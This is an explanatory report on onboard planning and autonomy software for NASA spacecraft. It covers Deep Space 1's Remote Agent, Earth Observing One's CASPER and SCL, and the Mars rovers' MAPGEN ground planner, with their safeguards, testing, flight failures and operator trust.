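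Pell and colleagues expected operators to begin at the lower levels and delegate more as their confidence grew. But in space the Remote Agent started at level 6, so if operators gained confidence gradually, they did so on the ground.

### How controllers could stop it

The RAX Manager started and stopped the Remote Agent and passed messages between it and the flight software. The manager was written in C, like the rest of the flight software, and was on board at launch. It responded to three messages. "Start" unpacked the Remote Agent into its reserved memory and gave it control, "stop" ended it cleanly, and "abort" killed it if the manager detected something abnormal. When the Remote Agent was not running, the manager discarded any messages meant for it, so the other programs on board did not have to check whether it was running.

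When controllers ended the experiment, the manager first cut off communication with the flight software and then stopped the Remote Agent, so a malfunctioning agent could not keep sending commands while it shut down. Nayak and colleagues call this tight control "an important factor in convincing the DS1 project" that controllers could easily recover the spacecraft. This is the developers' most direct explanation of what persuaded the project.

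The ordinary fault protection would also disable the Remote Agent if the agent took too long to resolve a fault. The agent ran at very low processor priority, just below the program that issued timed commands, so more urgent software ran first.

These arrangements protected the spacecraft better than the experiment. When the executive deadlocked on 18 May, neither the manager nor the fault protection ended the run, presumably because the equipment was healthy and parts of the Remote Agent were still working. People had to detect the problem by noticing that a command was missing.

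### Displays and rehearsals

The spacecraft team was less comfortable with the planner than with the Remote Agent's other two main components, so the developers ran an identical copy of it on the ground, which they called the planner's twin. The twin read the spacecraft's telemetry and got its asteroid files and turn times from a testbed with the same flight software. Bernard and colleagues found it especially useful for reassuring staff who had never worked with a planner, even though its asteroid files didn't match the spacecraft's on the day of the flight.

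The team also produced a predicted-events file, listing the actions the Remote Agent was likely to take and the commands it would send. Its immediate purpose was to help schedule staff, since specialists needed to be at their consoles when their equipment was in use. It also let operators compare what happened with a forecast, which was part of what they had valued in command sequences. Unlike a sequence, though, the forecast could become outdated whenever the spacecraft made a new plan.

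Other displays, such as the graph of the planner's search, showed what the software was doing at the time. One called Stanley diagrammed the spacecraft's equipment, with working parts in green and permanent failures in red. It used a ground copy of Livingstone to infer the equipment's full state from a small amount of telemetry. The team finished most of its tools late, and Bernard and colleagues concluded that only those that presented data in the most obvious way had been highly valuable.

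Operators relied very little on reading goals, because the two requests in the mission profile gave them almost no information about the next hour. The displays mostly showed plans, commands and equipment instead. The explicit plans and models still helped, because the developers could draw a plan as a set of timelines or run a second copy of a model on the ground.

The operators also rehearsed the experiment twice. The first rehearsal covered the opening hours of the 12-hour scenario and focused on the procedure for starting the Remote Agent. The second covered the whole two-day scenario. The software ran on a testbed with flight-type hardware and sent data to mission control, and operators monitored the key events and took breaks in between. They worked in much the same way during the flight, while the developers monitored the experiment around the clock.

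### Who could write the goals?

Only one or two of the developers could write a mission profile, so the operators depended on them even to tell the Remote Agent what to do.

Pell and colleagues describe the steps for adding a goal. Someone had to choose a type of goal that the planner's model recognized, fill in its times and settings, and write it in the planner's language. A ground copy of the Mission Manager then checked it against the rest of the profile. If it passed, controllers sent the file to the spacecraft, then a message telling the onboard Mission Manager to read it. The planner could still fail to find a plan, because nobody on the ground knew exactly what state the spacecraft would be in. Bernard and colleagues add that each new profile needed its own validation.

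During the flight, the operators relied on a few specialists as well as on the software. They may have accepted the Remote Agent as much because of those specialists as because of anything it did.

In August 1997 the developers asked David Lehman, the project's manager, how they could persuade a future science mission to use the Remote Agent. He replied that the mission's manager would ask what the software would make easier, how anyone would test it when ordinary flight software was already hard to test, and which phases of a mission needed it. None of these questions was about whether people could read the goals.

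### Why did the project accept new goals but refuse new code?

After the deadlock, the project accepted the developers' new six-hour scenario but refused their small correction to the executive's code.

The refusal was consistent with how both teams had been treating late changes, and a correction to thread-coordination code with one night of testing was unlikely to be approved. The developers' change control board had considered 66 requests since January, looking at the specific lines of code each would alter, and had rejected 18. Bernard and colleagues say that the rejection rate rose steadily, but their figures suggest a late jump, from 12 of the first 56 requests to 6 of the last 10. Closer to the flight, the project set up its own board to review changes to the Remote Agent.

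The new scenario was easier to accept because it left the program unchanged. The planner would check the goals against the existing domain model, and the team could run all six hours on a testbed before asking for approval. Faulty goals would probably produce a bad plan or no plan during that run, whereas a fault in the correction to the program might stay hidden for thousands of runs, as the original error had.

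People could change what the spacecraft would do by changing its goals, without touching its flight code. This is some of the best evidence that explicit goals made the Remote Agent more acceptable. A new command sequence has the same advantage, but using goals was faster if Nayak was right that the ground team would have needed days to write the plan by hand.

Nayak and fellow developers thought it unsurprising that the project refused the correction, but "remarkable" that it accepted the new scenario so readily. They took this readiness as a sign of great confidence in the Remote Agent, and gave the same explanation for the project's willingness to skip the 12-hour test.

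A less flattering explanation is that the project saw little risk in a short run of software it could easily stop. On Monday evening, before anyone noticed the deadlock, Rayman had written that a brief second experiment would follow later in the week, so the project already had a run like Friday's in mind. On Wednesday evening, after the meeting at which the developers say the project agreed to go ahead, he said the run still depended on an analysis of the risk. When he later explained the decision, he wrote that the risk of the bug interfering was acceptable and did not mention confidence in the Remote Agent.

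How likely was a second deadlock? The developers based their low estimate on clean ground tests, but the error had appeared in about 20 hours of operation in flight. If we assume a constant rate and count only those hours, the chance of a deadlock during a six-hour run would be

1 − e^(−6/20) ≈ 0.26

If we also count the 300 hours of clean testing on JPL's flight system testbed, the chance falls to

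1 − e^(−6/320) ≈ 0.02

One failure was too few for a good estimate of how likely another was, and nobody knew whether the timing on the ground resembled the timing in flight. The project could still proceed because the first deadlock had lasted for hours without harming the spacecraft, and the team had a contingency procedure.

The project had only one week left and gave the time to the test that covered more of the objectives. This is a simpler explanation for skipping the 12-hour test than confidence.

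It is not possible to separate the two explanations from these decisions alone.

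## What did later onboard planners change, and what did flying them show?

NASA's Earth Observing One satellite gave operators far more time than Deep Space 1 did to find out whether they could trust an onboard planner. The Remote Agent's two runs on Deep Space 1 lasted 35 hours in all. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) credits Earth Observing One's planner with over 12 years of operational use between 2003 and 2017. The Remote Agent made separate plans in batches, while Earth Observing One's planner kept one plan going and repaired it. Some of the newer planner's goals came from software that analyzed the satellite's pictures. The failures its developers described led to lost observations and contacts with Earth but did not harm the satellite. The most common cause was a mistake in a model.

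Earth Observing One went into orbit in November 2000 to test new instruments for photographing land, and it had finished its planned one-year mission by January 2002. NASA therefore had less to lose by experimenting with it, as with Deep Space 1. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2006) acknowledge in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* that they could accept more risk than the team of a newly launched spacecraft could.

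JPL led development of the new software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment. It combined image analysis with a planner called CASPER and an executive called SCL. CASPER was the flight version of ASPEN, a planner JPL had built for use on the ground.

### Repairing a plan instead of starting again

After a failure, the Remote Agent had to wait for a completely new plan. CASPER could instead start with a plan that broke some of its rules and change it until it broke none. Its developers called each violation a conflict.

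Tran, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, give an example in which new observations need more space than the satellite's data recorder has:

1. CASPER checks the plan against its model and lists the conflicts, including the shortage of recorder space.
2. It selects one conflict to work on, in this case the shortage.
3. It selects a kind of repair. It could free some space, delete an observation or move one to another time, and here it moves one.
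4. It selects an observation to move and a new start time.
5. It makes the change and repeats the process until no conflicts remain.

This method, called iterative repair, also handled unexpected events. The satellite's instruments often recorded several seconds longer than planned, which used more storage space. CASPER then corrected its estimate of the free space and repaired any conflicts this caused later in the schedule, leaving the rest of the plan in place.

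Iterative repair can't guarantee that it will find a valid plan whenever one exists. The Remote Agent had also lost that guarantee once its developers added hand-written search rules. When planning became difficult, CASPER could delete a low-priority observation and carry on, so the mission would normally lose a picture, whereas the Remote Agent might have been left with no plan at all.

CASPER shared about half of a 12-megahertz processor with the executive and the image analysis, and took about eight minutes to plan each observation (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2005, *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*). A week's schedule contained over 100 observations, each with about 78 activities. A detailed plan for the week would have needed an estimated 224 megabytes of memory, but CASPER had 32 (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005, *Using Autonomy Flight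 Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*). CASPER therefore kept a rough plan for the week and filled in the details for no more than the next day, adding detail to approaching observations and deleting finished ones.

The Remote Agent had left most start and end times as ranges. The Earth Observing One team gave up some of that flexibility to speed up the planner's search, which made some plans slightly worse. For example, if a camera heater needed between 30 and 60 seconds to warm up, the model always allowed 60.

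### From one image to the next

On 7 May 2004, the software used one picture to set a new goal and then took a second picture, all without human help. Chien and colleagues published the times of these steps in 2006.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:40 | The satellite photographs Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica |
| 13:50–14:18 | The software copies image data from the recorder into memory |
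| 14:18–14:47 | Image analysis detects increased heat |
| 14:47–15:03 | CASPER schedules another picture of Erebus and drops one of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy |
| 15:58 | The satellite sends a summary to Earth at its next contact |
| 20:10 | The satellite photographs Erebus again |

The image software counted hot pixels and compared the count with one from an earlier picture. The increase triggered a new goal to photograph Erebus again. This observation replaced one of Stromboli, based on priorities that scientists had set beforehand.

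CASPER had to work out everything else the new picture required. It found the next suitable pass over the volcano and made sure the satellite would have the right pointing, enough power and recorder space, and the necessary calibration images. SCL expanded each planned activity into commands. It checked that the satellite was in the required state before it sent a command, and checked afterward that the command had worked. The ordinary flight software handled these commands like commands from Earth.

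The second picture came six and a half hours after the first. Under the older process, sending down and processing the first picture normally took 7 to 14 days, and people planned observations another 5 to 12 days ahead. They could hurry an urgent request, but only with a lot of extra work.

The goal of photographing Erebus again came automatically from a rule that people had written. An operator who read the goal could tell what the satellite would do, but not whether the volcano had become more active.

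### When the software misreads a picture

Castano, Mazzoni and colleagues (2006), in *Onboard Classifiers for Science Event Detection on a Remote Sensing Spacecraft*, describe how the satellite looked for sea ice breaking up. A classifier labeled each pixel as water, ice, snow, land or cloud, or left it unclassified. The software reported a break-up if the picture met two conditions:

(cloud + unclassified) / all pixels < 60%

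(snow + ice) / (snow + ice + water) < 86%

In other words, enough of the surface had to be visible, and enough of the visible sea had to be open water.

The classifiers labeled just over 80% of pixels correctly but were much worse at recognizing ice. When the team tested one built by machine learning, only 40% of the pixels it labeled as ice were ice according to an expert, and it missed about half of the real ice.

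Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, of which 2,000 are cloud, 7,200 are snow and ice, and 800 are water. The frozen share of the cloud-free pixels is 7,200/8,000, or 90%, so there is no break-up to report. If the classifier mistakes 400 ice pixels (4% of the picture) for water, the frozen share falls to 85% and the software wrongly reports a break-up.

Everything after that sensing mistake, including the goal layer, could work correctly. The software would issue a properly formed goal, CASPER would find a plan that satisfied every rule, and SCL would carry it out. The satellite would still take an unnecessary second picture of solid ice, perhaps in place of a more useful observation.

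The example makes the classifiers look a bit worse than they are, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel out and the team chose generous thresholds. Castano and colleagues report no false alarms in flight. On 1 December 2004 the learned classifier correctly found open water near South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, and the satellite photographed the area again two days later. But Sherwood and colleagues found in ground tests that clouds or heavy smoke could make the flood detector fail.

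A false alarm leaves a second picture for people to examine. A missed event may be harder to discover, because the satellite could discard pictures in which the software had found nothing of interest, including the ones that would show the mistake.

### Safeguards at several levels

*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) defines safety as the health and continued operation of the spacecraft. By that definition, taking an unnecessary picture of sea ice is wasteful but not unsafe.

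Specialists in each part of the satellite listed ways the new software might damage it. The team then added every safeguard that took a reasonable amount of work, often at several levels.

| Level | Instrument stays on too long and overheats | Sunlight enters an uncovered instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Ground staff | Check that a switch-off command follows each switch-on command soon enough | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
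| CASPER | Plans both commands within the time limit | Plans turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Switches the instrument off when the limit passes | Blocks turns while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into a safe state |

The autonomy software also ran on the second of the satellite's two processors, separate from the main flight software. All its commands passed through a single program that controllers could shut off, much like the manager program that contained the Remote Agent.

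These levels were less independent than the table suggests, because the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. A generated check can catch changes between planning and execution, such as the recorder leaving its required mode. But if the rule in the model is wrong, the check will be wrong too.

*Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, by Cichy, Chien and colleagues, includes a rule for calibrating one of the instruments. According to the comment beside it, the instrument's cover must be open, but the rule requires it to be closed. The generated check contains the same contradiction. The rule may well be right, since some calibrations need darkness, but an engineer could not find out by comparing the rule with the check, because the two would always agree.

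### Six simulated years of tests

The satellite had been flying for about three years when engineers and operators reviewed the models, so the team could test the models against real operations. The team had CASPER generate commands for observations the satellite had already made, then compared them with the commands the ground team had sent. A difference in order could mean the model was missing a rule. The team also replayed telemetry from the real observations. The Remote Agent's developers had no such record when they began, because Deep Space 1 had not yet flown.

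Exhaustive testing was again impossible. Cichy and colleagues calculate that even with only two values for each input, there would be 2³⁶ combinations, or over 68 billion. Running them one at a time, at three hours each, would take more than 20 million years.

The team therefore started from an expected scenario and varied it, as the Remote Agent's testers had done. Some tests changed the inputs at random, mostly within acceptable limits. Others changed the state of the simulated satellite during a run. Each test covered seven days of operations. In the first six months, the automated tests covered more than six simulated years. Before a version could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for a simulated year on workstations, a month on intermediate machines and a week on testbeds with flight-type processors.

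A separate safety monitor was probably the best part of this campaign. Its developers built it without any knowledge of CASPER's or SCL's models. It read only the output commands and compared them with the safety rules. It could therefore detect the effects of a rule missing from both models, if someone in the safety review had thought of it.

The tests were weaker on rare timing errors. Cichy and colleagues concentrated on the models because they considered CASPER and SCL mature, which resembles the Remote Agent team's reasoning about its executive. They also recognized that many timing effects would appear only with the flight processor and operating system, and there the requirement was just one week. If failures occur at a constant average rate, software that fails once every 56 hours still has a 5% chance of running for a week without failing:

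e^(−168/56) ≈ 0.05

The team had limited time and money, so it worked hardest to prevent failures that could endanger the satellite and regarded a missed observation as tolerable.

### What went wrong in flight?

In their 2005 paper, Tran and colleagues describe four problems in detail. None of them damaged the satellite. Two involved rules in the models.

On 15 July 2004, the satellite was due to send its stored images to Earth. SCL's model mistakenly required the radio's voltage and current to be at the right levels before the radio was switched on, although the readings were valid only once it was on. SCL therefore blocked the transmission, and operators had to start it by hand. SCL also protected the images by blocking the next command, which would have erased the recorder, because another rule correctly required a successful transmission first.

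The team's testbed had no radio, and its simulated readings always showed the levels of a radio that was switched on, so the tests could not reveal the mistake. The rule was written in a readable form, and spacecraft engineers and operators had reviewed the models, but the mistake still reached orbit. This is good evidence against relying on readability alone. Someone who knows that the radio must have the right voltage may read the rule and agree with it without thinking about when the reading becomes valid.

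The problem on 31 January 2005 began when operators held an unscheduled contact and switched the radio on themselves. CASPER's model allowed the radio to go only from off to on or from on to off. The next scheduled contact was due to start by switching the radio on, which conflicted with the model because the radio was already on. CASPER resolved the conflict by deleting the contact.

The operators switched the radio off at the end of their session, so the conflict would have resolved itself. CASPER did not restore the deleted contact, because it was too risky to add one so close to its start time. The model was too narrow, and the engine made the damage worse by repairing the conflict immediately, without waiting to see whether it would last. The team removed the rule. Tran and colleagues suggest that a planner could delay such repairs until they become necessary, but that method was still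 experimental and did not fly on the satellite.

The other two problems arose outside the goal layer. On 1 April 2004, a time-code error in the flight software caused SCL to record a successful copy of an image into memory as a failure. Two analyses depended on that copy. CASPER had already committed to the first and could no longer withdraw it, but SCL checked its requirements and blocked it. The second was an hour away, so CASPER had time to remove it from the plan. Both programs responded sensibly to false information, as the Remote Agent had after its missing confirmation, so neither analysis ran.

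On 26 February 2005, a spike in processor load kept SCL from detecting that an instrument cover had closed. SCL resent the command, which did no harm because the cover was already closed. Tran and colleagues recommend checking more than one reading before concluding that a command has failed.

In 2006, Chien and colleagues described another problem, this one in how planning connected to execution. Suppose the plan has a device switching on at 10:00, but the command goes out slightly early. The satellite's measured power use rises, and CASPER still adds the increase predicted for 10:00, so it counts the device twice. In the worst case, CASPER deletes later activities to fix a power shortage that doesn't exist. The figures are correct again at 10:00, but the activities may already be gone.

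Safety checks could also cause trouble. An early version of SCL checked many more constraints before each command. Sherwood and colleagues found that, on such a slow processor, the checks delayed commands so much that instruments switched on late and stayed on too long. The team had to simplify both the code and the model.

Diagnosing problems from the ground was difficult because CASPER's telemetry packet could hold only 248 bytes. The packet recorded which conflict CASPER had chosen to repair and how, but not the alternatives. Engineers could replay those choices if they reproduced the starting conditions, which the Remote Agent's team had failed to do with its asteroid file. They could also request more detailed logs. But Tran and colleagues warned in 2004 that if CASPER got stuck in an endless loop, engineers would have no way to tell which part of the code was responsible.

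The team later added Livingstone 2, a successor to the Remote Agent's diagnosis software that could keep track of several possible faults at once. It detected faults but did not respond to them. It was not running during the four problems, and it would not have diagnosed failures inside CASPER or SCL anyway, because its model, like the original Livingstone's, covered only the spacecraft's equipment.

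These cases all come from the developers and from the first two years of flight. They help show how the software failed, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it failed over its whole life.

### What did the satellite gain?

The team handed over control gradually. It tested cloud detection on board in March 2003 and the path for sending commands in May. In July the satellite carried out plans that CASPER had made on the ground. CASPER controlled its first scientific observation in January 2004, and in April the image analysis began to trigger new observations. The software became the satellite's main planning system that November. The Remote Agent, by contrast, had started at its highest level of autonomy.

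By 2005, Sherwood and colleagues had reported over 200 experiments in which the software responded to its own image analysis, and over 2,000 images that it had planned. Annual labor costs for the ground team fell from $2.5 million to $1 million, although ground automation contributed to the drop. Chien and colleagues say the savings were instrumental in extending the mission from 2005 to 2007. This record is better evidence of operator trust than a successful demonstration, because people relied on the planner for routine work.

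By the developers' figures, the software reduced 97,350 megabytes of images to 837 megabytes of selected results, a factor of 116. That factor is a good measure of how much radio time the satellite saved. The developers also say the software increased the scientific return from each megabyte sent to Earth more than a hundredfold. This claim needs more caution, because the factor measures scientific value only if the software selected the right data and the rest was worthless.

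Sherwood and colleagues also estimate a total benefit of $115.5 million over five years. Of this, $108 million comes from valuing the original images at $1,000 each and assuming the software made the scientific return ten times more valuable. The remaining $7.5 million, which is much easier to believe, comes from lower operating costs.

The project also tested the idea that engines could move from one spacecraft to another. JPL first prepared the software for TechSat-21, then switched to Earth Observing One because TechSat-21's launch was uncertain. About 200,000 of CASPER's 223,000 lines of code carried over, along with about 200,000 of SCL's 214,000. The team had to rewrite all the models, but it reached its first test flight in about 18 months. This reuse strongly supports what the Remote Agent's developers had said.

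### Joining the planner and the executive

CASPER also flew on a small satellite called IPEX for 14 months, starting in 2013. Reich and Chien class that flight as a technology demonstration and the one on Earth Observing One as operational use. The developers tested the software for both missions mainly by running scenarios.

On Earth Observing One, CASPER and SCL used separate models of the satellite. This let the team write rules for planning and step-by-step procedures for execution, but the two models could be inconsistent. Sherwood and colleagues concluded that a single model would be easier to validate, and pointed to IDEA, a design from NASA's Ames Research Center in which planning and execution used the same model.

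JPL's Mission Data System, a software design for goal-based control, defined a goal much as the Remote Agent's executive had, as a constraint on a state over time:

*x*(*t*) ∈ *C* for *t*₁ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₂

Here *x* is the state and *C* is the set of acceptable values. "The radio is on from 10:00 to 10:10" is such a goal, and it doesn't matter who switched the radio on. If CASPER's model had expressed the January 2005 contact this way, a radio that was already on would not have caused a conflict, though an operator switching it off at 10:05 still would have.

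MEXEC, another JPL program, combined planning and execution. Operators describe each task by the conditions it needs and the effects it should have, and MEXEC uses that description to both schedule and monitor the task. It flew as a demonstration on the small satellite ASTERIA from 4 to 20 September 2019.

This approach removes one weakness in the handover, because the planner and the executive can no longer have different rules for the same task. It would not by itself have prevented the Remote Agent's deadlock or its lost confirmation, because a combined program can still have badly coordinated threads and still depends on messages from the rest of the spacecraft. The program also has to commit to each command at some point, and new information may then arrive too late to change it, as happened with the first image analysis on 1 April 2004.

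JPL next planned to use MEXEC on CADRE, a group of small Moon rovers. In February 2025, Reich and Chien listed that flight as scheduled for that year.

JPL has also begun to extend Earth Observing One's method to groups of satellites. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes a demonstration called FAME, which made its first flights in fall 2024 and is due to last three years and include up to 50 assets. FAME includes dynamic targeting, in which a satellite uses its own observations to decide where to point next. One satellite's observations can also prompt another to look at the same place. If the first satellite misinterprets its data, the mistake could use up observing time on several others, even if each plans and carries out its new goal correctly.

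## Why did the 2004 Mars rovers keep their planner on Earth?

NASA kept the planner for its 2004 Mars rovers on Earth mainly because scientists had to choose new goals every day, and people had to understand and approve each plan before a rover acted on it. Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004 to look for signs of past water, and what each should do next depended on its latest data. Scientists could write a rule in advance for when Earth Observing One should photograph a volcano again, but it would have been much harder to write a rule for choosing which rock in an unexplored crater a rover should spend a day studying.

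The planning tool was called MAPGEN, short for Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator. "Mixed-initiative" means that people and software build the plan together. MAPGEN combined two existing programs, APGEN and EUROPA. APGEN was a plan editor that JPL had used on several missions. EUROPA was an automated planner from NASA's Ames Research Center, and an earlier version of it flew in the Remote Agent, according to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews. EUROPA kept the flexible start and end times of the Remote Agent's planner.

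*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* reports that the rover mission found the approach used in most automated planning unacceptable. In that approach, an operator loads the goals, pushes a button and waits for a complete plan. The mission objected because whoever made the plan had to defend it before scientists and engineers, and because nobody could write down everything that made a plan good. The paper is about a ground tool, but both objections apply even more strongly to an onboard planner, whose plans nobody could review beforehand. The rover's computer also drew so much power that the team ran it sparingly. And because the team could send new commands every sol, keeping the planner on Earth was less of a drawback than it would have been for a spacecraft out of contact for a week.

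### From requests to commands

A radio signal took between 6 and 44 minutes to reach the rovers and return, so nobody could steer them directly. In *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009) describe an early routine in which a rover sent its data late in the Martian afternoon, then slept through the night while people on Earth prepared its next day. According to Bresina and colleagues, the team had 19.5 hours to do this. At first the team lived on Mars time, starting about 40 minutes later each day.

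Scientists and engineers first worked out the rover's location, condition and surroundings. The scientists then agreed on observations and prioritized them. They asked for more than the rover could do because they had only rough estimates of its power and time at this stage and did not want to leave any unused.

Next, the lead scientist and an engineer used a program called the Constraint Editor to enter the conditions that would make each observation useful. To measure how the atmosphere was changing, for example, a rover might have to take three pictures an hour apart. The scientists went off shift as the engineers came on, so the engineers had to make the plan without them, using these written constraints to understand what the scientists wanted.

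A specialist called the Tactical Activity Planner then combined the science requests with engineering tasks, such as testing a heater, and built the day's plan in MAPGEN. The tool added supporting activities, including periods when the rover's computer had to be awake. The specialist presented the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and engineers criticized it but usually accepted it, sometimes with small changes. Other staff turned the approved plan into commands, tested them and sent them to Mars.

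The rovers therefore still received command sequences. The driving sequences contained conditional steps, and onboard software could avoid some obstacles, but the goals and the reasons for the schedule stayed on Earth.

A day's plan often had more than 100 constraints, and NASA's description of the Constraint Editor calls entering them without omissions or errors "very difficult". If someone forgot to specify the spacing between the three atmospheric pictures, MAPGEN could schedule them one after another without breaking any rule, and the data would be useless. The editor displayed which activities had no constraints yet and detected constraints that contradicted each other, but it could not detect that a spacing of ten minutes should have been an hour.

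### How moving one picture shifts the others

With APGEN alone, a person could put an activity anywhere and find out afterward that it broke a rule. MAPGEN enforced the rules during editing. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. If the user tries to drag the activity past 10:30, it stops at 10:30.

Activities that depend on each other are more complicated. Suppose a rover must take three pictures between 10:00 and 11:30, starting each at least 30 minutes after the one before. A user drags the first picture from 10:00 to 10:20.

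| Picture | Original start | Possible range | Start after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00 | 10:00–10:30 | 10:20 |
| B | 10:40 | 10:30–11:00 | 10:50 |
| C | 11:20 | 11:00–11:30 | 11:20 |

Picture B has to move because 10:40 is now too close to A. Picture C can stay where it was, which is exactly 30 minutes after B's new time. The user could not have dragged A beyond 10:30, because B and C would not have fit before 11:30.

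MAPGEN kept such changes small by storing a reference schedule, which was normally the plan the user had just been looking at. If an activity started at *t* in that schedule, and the constraints now allowed any start from *l* to *u*, its new start time was

min(max(*t*, *l*), *u*)

The activity stayed at *t* if it could and otherwise moved to the nearest permitted time. MAPGEN then recalculated the ranges for the remaining activities and went on to the next one. Bresina and colleagues wanted the automatic functions to feel unobtrusive, and this method kept people's adjustments unless they broke a constraint.

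Some rules only prohibited two activities from overlapping. For instance, the rover could not move its arm while driving, but it could do either first. MAPGEN had to choose an order and then treated that choice as a constraint. If a user dragged the arm activity toward a later drive, MAPGEN pushed the drive later to preserve the order. To swap them, the user needed a separate command that suspended these ordering choices until the move was complete.

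The constraints that made small edits easy also made large ones difficult. By 2009 a plan could cover up to three sols, and people sometimes wanted to move an observation from one sol to another. Barrett and colleagues report that such a move was possible but violated so many established constraints that people, short of time, rarely asked for it.

### Which automatic functions did people use?

MAPGEN could plan everything at once, and by its own measure it did this well, producing plans with nearly as many observations as possible. People rarely used this function because the plans had no structure that was easy to follow, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. The plans also often did not reflect preferences that people had been unable to enter.

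Users preferred to select a few observations and have MAPGEN fit them into the existing plan. Repeating this produced roughly the same plan as scheduling everything at once, but users could follow and adjust the plan as it grew. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any time, which was valuable near a deadline. For finer control, a user could choose one activity and an approximate time, and MAPGEN would search for a valid plan that put the activity as close to that time as possible.

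Observations that were not in the plan stayed in a separate window called the hopper, and users could send activities back there. MAPGEN limited how long it searched for a way to fit each activity into the plan, based on the activity's priority, and left the observation in the hopper if it reached that limit. This kept the tool fast, but a rejected observation might have fitted if the search had continued. Users could notice a rejection and try something else.

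People also asked to freeze part of a plan while the software changed the rest, and to work temporarily with a plan that broke some rules, but MAPGEN allowed neither. EUROPA could not calculate the effects of a change in a plan that contained contradictions, so MAPGEN kept the plan consistent at all times. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never had the chance to build it.

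### Why would an observation not fit?

Bresina and colleagues write that their clearest lesson from the mission was the need for better explanations. Users particularly wanted to know why MAPGEN could not insert an activity or move it further.

*Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) describes a real case in which a user tried to add a reading by the alpha particle X-ray spectrometer, an instrument on the rover's arm that identifies chemical elements. The plan already contained another reading by the same instrument, followed by one with a different spectrometer, the Mössbauer. MAPGEN had scheduled the rover to switch on the Mössbauer before a radio session with an orbiter, because the two could not overlap.

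| Part of the schedule | Time |
|---|---|
| New alpha particle reading | 8 h 39 min |
| Existing alpha particle reading | 8 h 11 min |
| Moving the arm and switching on the Mössbauer | 4 min |
| Required gap before the radio session | 7 min |
| Total needed | 17 h 1 min |
| Available before the radio session | 12 h 28 min |

MAPGEN detected the problem by adding up minimum gaps around a closed chain of times. The activities needed at least 61,239 seconds. The fixed interval between the start of the plan and the radio session counted as −44,874, since it could not stretch. The sum should never be more than zero, but here it was

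61,239 − 44,874 = 16,365

so the plan was about four and a half hours short.

In the original system, the explanation for this failure was a chain of 49 links, many of them internal details such as the steps within one reading. Other explanations had hundreds of links. The specialists who built the plans had no time to study these explanations, and only the developers used them, to debug the system. However, users found the explanations helpful in the Constraint Editor, which dealt only with constraints that people had entered.

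The simple remedy was to use the Mössbauer after the radio session, so that both alpha particle readings would fit and nothing had to be dropped. (Bresina and Morris write that both readings then fitted before the session, but by their own figures the two take nearly 17 hours, so the second presumably continued during the session.) The obstacle was MAPGEN's own choice of order, which its interface did not show, so a user could know every goal and flight rule and still not know why the observation would not fit.

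Bresina and Morris built a version that compressed the chain and explained it in two statements, one about the room the new reading needed and the other about the ordering that prevented it. To recommend a repair, it listed the pairs of activities in the chain that could not overlap, then looked for the smallest set of activities that included at least one from each pair. The existing alpha particle reading could not overlap with the Mössbauer reading, and the Mössbauer reading could not overlap with the radio session. Because the Mössbauer reading was in both pairs, the software recommended removing it, adding the new reading and then putting the Mössbauer reading back. This worked in this case, but the developers had not yet tested the explanations with users, who were few and busy running the mission.

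### Preferences the tool could not hold

MAPGEN's constraints described what was acceptable and said very little about what was better. Bresina and colleagues give several examples:

- A scientist could require three atmospheric pictures to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest spacing possible.
- A spectrometer reading could have a window from 10:00 to 15:00, but not a preference for close to noon.
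- The model could set a minimum battery level, but not a preference for ending the plan with more charge.
- Scientists had opinions about which combinations of cuts would be least painful, which a simple priority for each observation could not express.

The reference schedule gave users a limited way to suggest start times. They could also tighten and loosen constraints until the result looked right, but this took too long.

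The software needed a way to combine preferences as well as store them. Suppose one plan satisfies two scientists' preferences to degrees of 0.9 and 0.3, and another satisfies both to 0.5. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for the less satisfied scientist. Bresina and colleagues were studying both ways of comparing plans, along with two others. In a follow-up paper, *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences*, Bresina, Khatib and McGann (2006) looked for methods that would not make users wait too long.

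Smith (2012), a planning researcher at NASA Ames, argues in *Planning as an Iterative Process* that there was a more basic difficulty, because the scientists did not begin the day with clear goals or preferences. They worked these out by proposing options and learning what was possible, and MAPGEN was used only after they had finished. Smith wanted a planner that could offer several quite different plans during the discussion and answer questions such as what would happen if an activity waited until 4 p.m. The criticism is convincing because MAPGEN's users had asked for much the same thing. For instance, they wanted to know what they would have to give up to drive further, which MAPGEN could not show them.

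### Did the rovers do more science?

The only published figure is an estimate by mission personnel that MAPGEN increased the mission's science by 20% to 40%. Kanna Rajan, who led the MAPGEN project, and his team reported it in the NASA release. The release does not explain how the personnel measured science or what they compared MAPGEN with. Ai-Chang and colleagues also say that engineers achieved more science in less time, but give no number. People who used the tool every day were well placed to judge whether it helped, but 20% to 40% is best read as their impression.

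Early in the mission, with MAPGEN already in use, planning the activities for one sol took up to four hours. By 2009 the team could often plan as many as three sols in under 45 minutes. Barrett and colleagues attribute this mainly to a new step, making a rough "skeleton" plan in an Excel spreadsheet, which let scientists see early on how much time and energy they had. The skeleton usually took less than 15 minutes to make, and it was often accurate enough that the team did little more than inspect the plan in MAPGEN. The team could design the skeleton only after learning, over months of experience, which patterns recurred from day to day.

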